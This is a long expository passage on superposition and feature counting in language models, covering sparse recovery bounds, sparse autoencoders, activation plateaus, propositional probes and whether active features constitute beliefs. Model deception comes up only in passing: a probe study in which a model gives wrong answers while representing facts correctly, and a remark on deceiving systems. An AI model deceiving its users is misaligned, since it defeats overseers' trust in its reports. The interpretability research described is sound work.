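This condition is often far too strict. In the example with a million random directions, the largest of the roughly 500 billion overlaps would be about 0.11, so the condition would guarantee uniqueness only up to about five active features. Even the best arrangement of a million directions could not raise this limit to 100. *Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) gives the condition in the equivalent form μ < 1/(2k − 1), which for 100 active features requires every overlap to be below about 0.005. By the Welch bound, fewer than 4,600 directions in 4,096 dimensions can have overlaps that small.

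The spark gives a much better result for random directions. Bruckstein and colleagues note that it is almost certain to be d + 1, the largest possible value, so no two combinations of up to d/2 features produce the same vector. In 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 2,048 active features. Any other combination that produced the same vector as the original 100 would have to include at least 3,997 features.

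Small overlaps do not guarantee such a large spark. In four dimensions, the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) is the sum of the first two coordinate axes and also the sum of (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). The same thing happens in the earlier arrangement of 8,192 directions, half of which are coordinate axes. Its overlap is only 1/64, but certain sets of 64 axes have exactly the same sum as 64 of the other vectors. Two patterns with no features in common, all at strength 1, can therefore produce the same vector. The million random directions have a much larger overlap but no such collisions, because they lack this arrangement's regular structure.

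### The width that different decoders need

Even when only one sparse combination of features fits a vector h, finding it can be hard. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million, too many to check. A practical alternative is to find the feature values that reproduce h and whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Standard algorithms can solve this convex problem efficiently, and the solution is often the sparsest one.

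Levine states that this method recovers the values exactly if the map from feature values to activation vectors changes the squared length of every list of values with at most 2k nonzero entries by a fraction of less than 1/√2, or about 71%. Two patterns with k active features each differ in at most 2k values, so the map cannot shrink their difference to zero, and they must produce different activation vectors.

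Random directions are likely to meet the condition if the layer is wide enough. For any one set of 2k features, the probability of too much distortion falls exponentially with the width d. The number of such sets grows roughly like (m/k)^(2k), whose logarithm is of order k log(m/k), so a width of that order makes failure on even one set unlikely. The required width is therefore proportional to the number of active features, k, apart from the logarithmic factor.

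Linear decoders need a much wider layer than sparse optimisation does. Elhage and colleagues wrote that storing features along directions makes them "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature with a weighted sum. Garg and colleagues treat storage and access as separate hypotheses. They considered a fixed linear readout that must recover each of m features to within ε whenever at most k are active, with values between −1 and 1. They proved that a width of order k² log m is enough and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. At a fixed tolerance, doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width a linear readout needs, but only about doubles the width needed for sparse optimisation.

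The proof that a width of order k² log m is enough uses random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k. At most k features interfere with any readout, each by less than ε/k, so the total error is below ε. Keeping the overlaps of m random directions below μ takes a width of order log m/μ², which is k² log m/ε² when μ = ε/k.

The proof that nearly as much width is necessary has to cover every linear readout, including those that use a separate probe for each feature. Garg and colleagues arrange the inner products between probes and feature directions in an m × m matrix, whose rank is at most d, the layer's width. If the layer is too narrow, Alon's bound on the rank of such matrices implies that any group of about m/4k features contains two that interfere by more than ε/k. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, there must then be so many interfering pairs that some probe has an inner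 product larger than ε/k in absolute value with the directions of at least 2k other features. At least k of these inner products have the same sign, and activating those k features produces an error greater than ε.

Even with a bias and a ReLU, the network still needs this much width. Garg and colleagues show that the lower limit still applies if each readout passes through an increasing function, because such a function cannot change which of two readouts is higher. The ReLU decoder for two opposite features worked because the two were rarely active together, and it failed when they were.

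For 100 active features out of a million, k² log m is about 138,000 and k log(m/k) is about 920, using natural logarithms. The example layer, with 4,096 dimensions, lies between the two. Both formulas leave out constants, so these figures are not actual widths. With the constant from Garg and colleagues' proof, the upper limit for an error of 0.5 is about 2.2 million dimensions, more than the million needed to give each feature its own perpendicular direction. Their lower limit does not apply to this example, because for these values of m and k it covers only errors above about 2.2.

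The reasoning behind the Welch bound settles this case. If each probe's inner product with its own feature's direction is scaled to 1, then in 4,096 dimensions the probes' inner products with all the other directions must have a root mean square of at least about 1/64, or 0.016. To keep every error below 0.5, each probe would need inner products smaller than 0.01 with all but about 200 of the other directions, and those exceptions could not raise the root mean square to 0.016. No linear readout can therefore achieve this accuracy for every pattern of 100 active features. The same argument shows that a layer would need at least about 9,700 dimensions to make it possible.

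The plain readouts in the example would be misleading if a feature were inactive while the 100 features whose directions overlap most with its own were active. With a million random directions to choose from, the inactive feature's readout would be about 6.2, while the active features' readouts would be only about 1.4.

### Typical patterns

Such patterns are extremely rare among all the possible ones. Vompa therefore considers a pattern chosen without regard to the directions, and asks how wide a layer must be for all m readouts to be within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. If the directions are random and there is no noise, it is enough that

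d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

This width is proportional to k instead of k². In a typical pattern, positive and negative interference partly cancel, so the total grows like the square root of k. In the worst case, all the interference has the same sign, so the total grows like k.

Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions for 100 active features out of a million, with an error of at most 0.5 and a 99% chance of success. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula allows up to 26 active features. This is consistent with the earlier result that a threshold of 0.5 picks up hundreds of inactive features when 100 are active. The guarantee is also weaker than that of Garg and colleagues, because a particular arrangement of directions may fail on some patterns of active features, even though nearly all random arrangements work for any given pattern.

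Vompa also tested whether nonlinear decoding helps with a trained language model, Qwen3-4B, by replacing the activation vectors in one layer with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting text. An autoencoder that chose its active features in a single step increased the prediction loss by 0.100. Another, which repeatedly chose a feature and subtracted its contribution, increased the loss by 0.041. A third, which repeatedly revised all its estimates together, did about as badly as the single-step version or worse. Subtraction can improve on a single-step reading in a real model, but the results do not show how many features were active, because Vompa limited each autoencoder to 32 active features in advance.

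### What the vector leaves open

If the list of directions and the possible values are fixed, an ambiguity comes from the vector itself only when more than one permitted combination of features produces that vector. In the example with a million features, only one combination of up to 2,048 features does, so the 27,400 inactive features above the threshold of 0.3 result from the reading method, and a better decoder removes them. In the pentagon, one feature at strength 0.62 produces the same vector as two at strength 1, and both combinations are permitted, so no decoder can determine how many features are active.

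A list of features seldom reproduces an activation vector exactly, which adds another ambiguity. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) notes that small disturbances can in general change a sparse solution drastically, but shows that the solution is stable if it is sparse enough and the directions are suitably arranged. Even then, noise can hide very faint features. The activation vector in the million-feature example has a length of about 10. Adding random noise of length 0.1 would shift a typical readout by only about 0.0016, but the largest shift among a million features would be close to 0.008. A decoder could not reliably distinguish features fainter than that from noise. If the error could point in any direction, it could line up with a feature's direction and imitate a feature with a strength of up to 0.1.

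The network's later layers also have to read the vector, and interference that sparse optimisation would remove can still affect what they compute. Vompa suggests that several layers together could do a more powerful kind of decoding, but says it is unknown how much language models do this.

All these results assume that the list of directions is already known. Levine points out that a trained network does not come with such a list, and researchers have to infer the directions and the feature values together from recorded activation vectors. The list they infer can change the count. If the list for the pentagon left out feature 2, no single feature could explain the vector of length 0.62, and the sparsest remaining explanation would be features 1 and 3.

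## How many features are active at once in trained language models

Researchers usually estimate a trained language model's features with a sparse autoencoder, and the number of active features they find depends on how they set up the autoencoder. Features below the autoencoder's cut-off may still matter, so several groups have tested whether a model's later layers respond to small changes in an activation vector.

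### Counts from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. For each feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by the resulting value and sums these products to approximate the original vector. The number of active features is the number of values above zero.

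Training reduces the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, which is the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant λ. For a single feature of strength x that is perpendicular to all the others, the best value f minimises

(x − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = x − λ/2, or at zero if x is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore removes features weaker than λ/2 from the count and lowers the measured strength of the rest by λ/2. A larger λ gives a lower count for the same activation vector.

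In their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5 after rescaling the activation vectors so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. Anthropic has not published the number of dimensions, but Chalmers estimates that it is more than 10,000. With 10,000 dimensions, a typical vector would have a length of 100, and a feature would count as active only if its strength were at least 2.5, or 2.5% of that length. A real encoder applies this cut-off only approximately.

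In each of the study's three autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, even though the largest autoencoder had 32 times as many features as the smallest. Chalmers's summary of the study gives around 100 active features out of 34 million, but the paper states only the limit of 300. About 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so about 12 million were active at least once.

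Other autoencoders fix the number of active features directly. Vompa's allowed 32 per token in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, so the difference between 32 and the 300 for Claude 3 Sonnet is not evidence that Qwen3-4B has fewer active features.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that setting the wrong number of active features can also distort the features an autoencoder learns. Its tests include simulations with 50 known features in 40 dimensions. Suppose that two perpendicular features are always active together at strength 1, and the autoencoder may use only one direction for them. Either feature's own direction leaves a squared error of 1, but the direction halfway between them reproduces the vector exactly. Training therefore favours a single merged feature, and the count is one instead of two.

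The setting also affects how much the features on the list influence the model's output. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) shifted activation vectors along autoencoder directions and measured the change in output. Directions from autoencoders with fewer active features had larger effects. Different lists can also fit the same activations equally well. In an example from Smith (2024), *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an autoencoder could describe three colours and three shapes with six separate features or with nine combinations. A red circle would count as two active features under the first description and one under the second.

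### What the autoencoder leaves out

The reconstructions in Templeton and colleagues' study accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Some of that could come from the penalty, which shrinks feature values. With 10,000 dimensions, reducing 300 feature values by 2.5 each would account for about 19 percentage points. The other 16 points could come from about 260 perpendicular features just below the cut-off, or from about 1,600 with a strength of 1. These figures are rough, and the remainder might instead contain structure that no list of directions describes well. But the number of active features could be several times the reported count.

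Researchers disagree about how much the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, describe an experiment in which Wes Gurnee replaced an activation vector with its autoencoder reconstruction. This changed the model's predictions more than substituting a random vector at the same distance from the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had missed something important. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison with random vectors that better resembled real variation in the activations, and the reconstruction errors no longer looked abnormally harmful.

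### Weak and strong activations

The sharp division between active and inactive features comes from the autoencoder, whose encoder sets most values to exactly zero. Active features can take any positive value, and one just above the cut-off may be only slightly stronger than one just below it.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether weak activations still reflect a feature's meaning. They took about 1,000 activations of each of four features and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the feature's description, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. When activations were strong, the text always matched well. When they were weaker, the text was a less specific match but often related. For instance, a feature for brain sciences responded to neuroscience books and also to psychology and related philosophy. The researchers had chosen features that were easy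 to interpret, so the pattern may be less clear for other features.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a similar pattern in a feature that was strongly active on line breaks in computer code and much more weakly active on some other kinds of blank space. In such cases, a weak activation carries some information about the input, and a threshold set high to exclude interference would also exclude that information.

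### Small changes and activation plateaus

Each layer of a language model adds its output to the residual stream, a running activation vector for each token. If the layers compute new features from overlapping ones, interference could build up across layers. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reasoned in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* that such a network would need some form of error correction, so small disturbances to its activations should have little effect on its output. A range of activations over which the output barely changes is called an activation plateau.

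Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus by moving from one prompt's activation vector to another's. They recorded the vectors A and B after the first layer, at the last token of each prompt. They ran the rest of the model on A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the final activations had moved from those for A. If the model responded in proportion to the change, this distance would rise linearly with α.

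For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the typical curve was flat at first, rose steeply near the middle and then flattened again. The rise was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. In one of the models, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign along the way, but the output typically made only one large jump.

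Some changes produce no plateau. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, the prompts "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same prompt ending in "dust" gave a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that both prompts lie in the same stable region, where the output changes only slightly and in proportion to the input. They also report that Google's Gemma models were an exception to their general results.

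*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer in which neurons apply a nonlinear function to weighted sums. Holding the output of these blocks constant while the input changed made the plateaus disappear. Doing the same to the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, made little difference. The plateaus were also flatter when there were more layers between the change and the measurement. Each layer seems to reduce small differences a little, so a faint signal may affect the next few layers but have almost no effect on the final output.

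Real activation vectors also have plateaus around them, but Giglemiani and colleagues found none around artificial vectors they built by combining autoencoder features. Combining plausible features at plausible strengths is therefore not enough to produce a vector that the model treats like a real one.

### Whether the model favours feature directions

A model might resist small changes in every direction equally, so plateaus alone do not show that it distinguishes features from interference. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activation vectors in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how far they had to rotate them before the activations near the end of the model changed by a set amount. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two directions in each pair.

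If the model responds only to the overall size of a change, an equal mixture should need to be just as large as a change along either direction alone, after allowing for differences in sensitivity. If the model favours the original directions, the mixture should have to be larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the difference with an exponent p. For two equally sensitive directions, their formula implies that an equal mixture must be larger by a factor of

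2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The factor is 1 when p is 2. As p grows it approaches 1.41, the value for a model that responds only when the change along one of the two directions passes a fixed threshold. For Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra size needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
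| Most active autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions found by searching for large effects on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Average difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |

The first three types are candidates for feature directions, and the last three are controls. For directions from paired prompts, the mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and several changes to the method.

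An exponent above 2 matters for superposition because a response with p = 2 depends on at most d independent directions, so it can't favour many more than d features over all their mixtures. But the measured preference is small. A change split evenly between two candidate features has to be only about 6% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect, so features in these models are far from acting like switches with their own thresholds.

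The true preference may be stronger, because the candidate directions are probably imperfect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the method to a small network whose feature directions they knew and found p between 3 and 3.4. When they tilted each direction until its inner product with the true one was about 0.8, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for language models. But even at p = 3.4, an equal mixture would need to be only about 15% larger.

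Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider explanations that do not involve error correction for individual features. For example, normal activations may lie on a curved surface in activation space, and the model may push nearby vectors back towards it. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high p also found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

These experiments mostly add new activity, and removing activity can have a different effect. Giglemiani and colleagues cite a finding by Jack Lindsey that deleting an active autoencoder feature harmed a model's performance much more than doubling the feature's strength did. A small response to extra activity therefore does not show that the existing activity had no effect.

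### Interference in the weights

Interference can also affect the connections between features. Multiplying a model's weight matrices together gives each pair of features a "virtual weight", which measures the direct effect of one feature on the other. When features share dimensions, their virtual weights can't all take independent values, so some pairs have connections that serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these connections interference weights.

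Olah and colleagues trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights matched across two networks trained from different random starting points, but the interference weights were unrelated. In a more complicated example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so one can't find the useful weights simply by picking out the large ones.

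Turner and colleagues then identified interference weights in a real but tiny language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The largest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" to any possible next fragment pushed the model towards predicting "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. The connection could therefore only make predictions worse, but other parts of the model usually outweighed it. It affected the output about a thousandth as much as the most effective connections from "IN" did.

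Most of the model's roughly 331 million virtual weights had almost no effect on its predictions, even in combination. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each weight affected the predictions and removed the least effective ones first. Removing 70% of them increased the prediction loss by only 0.01, compared with a total loss of about 3.3, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07.

But there was no natural point at which to stop, because the effectiveness of the connections from "IN" varied by ten orders of magnitude without splitting into effective and ineffective groups. Useful and harmful connections were mixed together in the middle of the range, and only the most effective were consistently useful. In a random sample of weights from the whole model, 47.6% improved predictions on average, so many weak connections may be slightly useful. These measurements are of weights, and the strengths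 of feature activations could be distributed differently. But the measurements show that some interference reaches a trained model's output and makes its predictions slightly worse.

### Overlaps between related features

In trained language models, related concepts tend to have related directions, whereas the calculations with random vectors treat every overlap as accidental. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, to a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words on scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. In the models, the direction for each of 32 scales is the average difference between the activation vectors for ten pairs of opposites.

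The positions of the words along these directions correlated with the human ratings, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. If words that people rated high on one scale also tended to be rated high on another, the directions for those two scales overlapped more in the models.

If the 32 directions were perpendicular, any three would account for about 9% of their total variance. The three most important dimensions actually accounted for more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. When Kozlowski and Boutyline shifted a word's activations towards "beautiful", the model's ratings of the word on other scales changed roughly in proportion to how much the directions for those scales overlapped with the "beautiful" direction. Some of this overlap might come from the method, because directions made from pairs of opposites could share a component such as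 good versus bad. Each direction might then be a mixture of several features.

Overlap can be useful when features are correlated. Two features that always have the same value can share one direction without losing information. More generally, if features are so correlated that their values vary along at most d dimensions, a linear decoder can recover all of them from a layer of width d. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference, because the overlap reinforces the signal. In its experiments, related features formed clusters in small networks that had few dimensions or were trained to keep their weights small.

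Interference is less like random noise when the active features are related. In the example with 100 active features among a million, positive and negative interference mostly cancelled. But if ten of the active features were related to the same inactive feature and each overlapped with it by 0.2, together they would raise its readout by 2, twice the strength of an active feature. A text about San Francisco is likely to activate many related features, so such cases may be much more common in language models than in random patterns.

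A decoder that knew all the directions might still remove this effect, but it is not always an error. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, between unrelated features that share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, which reflects real relationships between features. The paper gives the days of the week as an example of structural interference. A model might arrange them in a circle because they repeat in a fixed order.

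If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days would have an inner product of 0.62. If Monday were active at strength 1, Sunday and Tuesday would each have a readout of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 would count three active days. One could instead treat the day of the week as a single two-dimensional feature whose current value is Monday. The activation vector is the same under both descriptions, but the number of active features is three under the first and one under the second.

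Other features may lie along curves. Ivanov and colleagues cite work in which models doing arithmetic with repeating numbers represented the numbers along a helix, and a model trained on DNA arranged species on a curved surface according to their evolutionary relationships. A list of separate directions can approximate a curve by assigning a direction to each of several points along it. The number of directions then depends on how close the approximation is, and a position between two points can activate both of their directions.

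## What would make an active feature part of an occurrent belief

Most features resemble concepts, such as *Australia* or *hot*, whereas a belief is an attitude to a proposition, such as that Australia is hot. Even a settled list of active features would therefore not be a list of beliefs. Something in the network also has to combine the active concepts into a proposition, and something has to distinguish propositions the network accepts from those it wants, doubts or imagines.

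Some features may be exceptions. Chalmers notes that one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to encode that a piece of code is unsafe, which is close to a proposition. He adds that a feature could also encode an attitude such as uncertainty. But a network could hardly have a separate feature for every proposition it can represent. With 10,000 people, there are about 100 million propositions of the form "A admires B" alone.

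### The same concepts in different roles

The propositions "the model is trying to deceive its user" and "the user is trying to deceive the model" involve the same concepts in different roles. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a list of active concepts preserves this difference. They gave three language models sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying which one acted on the other. A linear probe on the full activation vector at the end of a sentence identified the roles with about 98% accuracy.

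They then kept only the part of each vector that its 16 most active "word directions" could account for. Each word direction makes the model more likely to produce a particular word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) had proposed these directions as a readable summary of a model's thinking. Accuracy from this part of the vector was only 57–59%, against 50% for guessing. Random sets of 16 directions gave slightly higher accuracy than the word directions.

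The result may not carry over to sparse autoencoders, whose features need not correspond to words. The most active word directions were often grammatical terms such as "noun", or meaningless fragments, so the list may have been a poor record of the concepts as well as the roles. These directions still affected how one of the three models handled roles. Deleting the ten most active ones at the noun cut the accuracy of that model's own answers about roles from 99% to 74%.

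The 98% figure has a limit too. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs of nouns and tested it on a third, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below 50%. The full vector contains information about who did what to whom, but this probe did not find a direction that represents it for all nouns.

### Reading propositions from activations

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) read whole propositions from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a model with 5,120 dimensions. Each input passage describes two people by country, occupation and favourite food. For example, a passage might begin, "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru."

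The first step uses a name probe, which has one direction for each name on a fixed list. Each direction is the average activation vector for its name minus the average for all the names. At each token, the probe takes the inner product of the activation vector with every direction and outputs the name with the highest result, or no name if none exceeds a threshold. A country probe does the same for countries. Together they identify Greg, Italy, Laura and Peru and where each appears in the text, but not who lives where.

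The next step is binding, which links each country to the right person. In earlier work, Feng and Steinhardt had found that the activation vector for a name is roughly the sum of two parts. One part identifies the name and the other works like a tag, and the vector for the person's country has a matching tag:

h(Greg) ≈ *Greg* + name tag 1

h(Italy) ≈ *Italy* + country tag 1

If one exchanges Greg's and Laura's tags and leaves everything else alone, the model answers as if Greg lived in Peru.

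To find the directions that carry the tags, Feng and colleagues moved both name tags to their midpoint and did the same with the country tags, so that the model did no better than chance at matching people to countries. They then shifted the name and country vectors slightly and measured which combinations of shifts raised the probability of the correct answer. The 50 most effective directions were enough to swap two people's countries. The binding score of a name and a country is a weighted inner product of their activation vectors within these 50 directions. For each country, the procedure takes the name with the highest score and outputs a proposition, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

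On passages built from simple templates, the procedure recovered exactly the right six propositions 97% of the time. The figure fell to 55% when the same facts appeared in short stories, and to 26% for Spanish translations of the stories. Many of the errors were small. For the stories, an average of 90% of the propositions in either the output or the correct list appeared in both. For the translations, the average was 78%. With three people in a passage, the binding scores no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

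The output is definite even though the scores behind it vary continuously. The procedure assigns every country it detects to exactly one name, however low the binding score, and the number of countries it detects depends on the threshold. It also supplies the relation between person and country. If a passage said that Greg had never lived in Italy, and the probes detected both, the procedure could still output LivesIn(Greg, Italy), because it has no other way to relate a person to a country.

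Researchers have since looked for relations in the activations. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a low-dimensional subspace that encodes an entity's index and a relation's index together, as a row and a column pick out a cell in a table. Its experiments cover five domains and two model families.

### Whether a shared tag makes a proposition

Two concepts with matching tags may not form a proposition. In the draft paper *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov distinguishes associative binding, in which separate representations share a tag, from structural binding, which combines them into a single representation. On this view, Feng and colleagues found only associative binding, and the probe, not the network, assembles the proposition.

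The exchange of tags is evidence against the last part of this claim. The model uses the tags to answer questions, so the pairing of Greg with Italy exists before any probe reads it. Tsvetkov replies to such evidence that interventions show only that a network uses some information, not that the information has the structure of a proposition. Whether that matters depends on what a belief requires. Chalmers holds that a system can have attitudes to propositions without a sentence-like internal code, and interpretivists, who attribute beliefs to explain behaviour, can agree.

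Tagging matters for counting beliefs, whichever side is right. The vectors for Greg and for Italy belong to different tokens, so neither alone carries the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. A complete list of the features active in one vector could therefore omit that proposition.

Whether the model believes what it represents is a further question. Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the template passages. Asking the model then recovered all six facts only 7% of the time, while their probes recovered them 98% of the time. The model therefore represented the facts correctly while giving wrong answers about them. But these representations might record only what the passage says, just as a reader of a novel can keep track of where the characters live without believing that they exist.

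### Conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They set no minimum for meeting these conditions, but state that the better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to treat it as a belief.

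Accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe reads from the network be mostly true on questions whose answers the network should know. For all-or-nothing beliefs, the degree of accuracy is the proportion that are true. For credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, one can use a scoring rule such as the Brier rule, which penalizes a credence of x in a true statement by (1 − x)².

A probe can be highly accurate on one set of statements without detecting truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had identified true statements more than 80% of the time. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth only in the original data.

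Coherence concerns how the beliefs fit together. A network that is confident that Paris is in France should have little confidence that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a sentence should not change its confidence. Coherence is a matter of degree. The credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and a sum of 1.02 is a smaller failure than 1.6. Herrmann and Levinstein do not demand perfect coherence, which people don't achieve either.

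Uniformity requires the network to encode truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. At one extreme, a single direction would represent truth for every statement, and at the other, no direction would do so consistently even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. A network that fails it might still track truth, but in different ways for different kinds of statements.

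The last condition, use, is that the network tends to rely on the representation when it produces its output. In one hypothetical example, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence it was using the representation. Such an intervention could change the advice every time, occasionally or never, so use can also be partial. Wrong answers do not rule out use, because a system that aims to deceive also does better if its beliefs are true.

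None of the four conditions has a natural cut-off, so there can be borderline cases of belief-like representation. But the conditions apply mainly to a network's whole way of representing truth, not to single activations. Coherence and uniformity, for example, can't be tested on a single state because they are relations among many states. If a network's way of representing truth is a borderline case, this affects the status of every belief encoded that way, faint or strong.

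### Activation strength, confidence and clear cases

A state can therefore vary in three respects that are easy to confuse: how strongly its features are active, how confident the system is, and how clearly the state counts as a belief. Suppose a language model reads a forecast that gives Alice Springs a 2% chance of rain tomorrow. The forecast is about rain, so the rain feature has a score of 9, but the model's credence that it will rain is 0.02. The model gives consistent estimates across different phrasings of the question and advises visitors to leave their umbrellas at home, so its estimate is a clear case of a belief-like state.

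Each of these can change while the others stay the same. If the forecast appears in a single line of a long article about hotels, the rain feature might score only 3, with the same credence of 0.02. If the forecast gives a 60% chance instead, the credence rises to 0.6 but the feature might still score 9. Or the model might estimate a 2% chance of rain but, when asked whether it will stay dry, estimate only a 50% chance of dry weather. The score and the first estimate are unchanged, but it is now doubtful whether the model has a belief about rain at all.

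Activation strength could still encode confidence in some cases. For example, the network might have a direction for truth, and a statement's position along it might correspond to the network's credence. This would have to be shown empirically for that direction, because readouts do not generally behave like probabilities. They can be negative or greater than 1, and they may be partly or wholly interference, so a readout of 0.4 for Alcatraz does not mean that the network is 40% confident of anything.

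### Whether belief comes in degrees

Many philosophers hold that belief comes in degrees. David Christensen, for example, observes that we are much more confident of some things we believe than of others, and that confidence can fall gradually as we encounter small pieces of counterevidence. Moon (2017), in *Beliefs Do Not Come in Degrees*, accepts this observation but argues that it shows only that confidence comes in degrees. To conclude that belief does too, one would have to assume that belief and confidence are the same thing.

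A related argument appeals to firmness. Daniel Hunter believes that 2 + 2 = 4 more firmly than he believes that Neanderthals buried their dead. Moon replies that a thing can have a property that comes in degrees without coming in degrees itself. A deer's mass comes in degrees, for example, but a deer does not. On Moon's account, firmness is how hard it would be for someone to give up a belief.

Moon also points out that one can have much confidence or little hope that something is true, but not "much belief" that it is. This argument is weaker, because speakers disagree about such sentences. Scott Sturgeon finds it natural to say that John believes something more than Jane does, while P. M. S. Hacker denies that one person can believe the same thing more than another. Moon concedes that arguments from language are unlikely to persuade his opponents. The thesis does not conflict with formal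 theories of credence, as long as they use "degree of belief" as a technical term.

Even if Moon is right that belief does not come in degrees, there can be borderline cases of belief. Moon lists dogs among the things that do not come in degrees, but dogs descend from wolves, and some of the animals in between were presumably neither clearly dogs nor clearly not dogs. The dispute does affect how many beliefs one counts. If every credence counts as a belief to some degree, the model in the example has a belief of degree 0.02 that it will rain and another of degree 0.98 that it won't. If belief is all-or-nothing, the model presumably has only the belief that it won't rain.

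### Thought logging

Chalmers's proposed thought log would record both the attitude and the credence. In the sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning the game. It judges, with a credence of 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. It then forms the goal of making that move and makes it. The log does not record how strongly any feature is active.

No existing method produces such a log for a large network. Feng and colleagues' probes cover only propositions built from fixed lists. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second turns the description back into a vector. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt vector close to the original. The descriptions can therefore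 express propositions that no one specified in advance. But the models are trained to rebuild the vector, not to list what the network takes to be true.

Even a perfect method for logging a system's attitudes might have to list infinitely many. A system that believes a proposition p arguably also believes "p or q" for every other proposition q. If the chess program believes that moving its queen to f8 will win, it is also disposed to accept that the move will win or it is raining. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to occurrent attitudes, such as active judgements. He also mentions logging only the most significant attitudes, or searching for those that meet some criterion.

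Whether the restriction makes the list finite depends on what makes a judgement active. If each active judgement needs some activity of its own, the list must be finite, because a finite network has only finitely many parts and states. The program might agree with the sentence about the moon if asked, but until then nothing in it has to correspond to that sentence.

The result is different if a state's content consists of the possibilities it rules out. Any activity that rules out every possibility in which p is false also rules out every possibility in which p and q are both false. The same activity would then count as an active judgement that p or q, for every q, so the restriction would not shorten the list without a further rule that separate entries in the log need separate activity.

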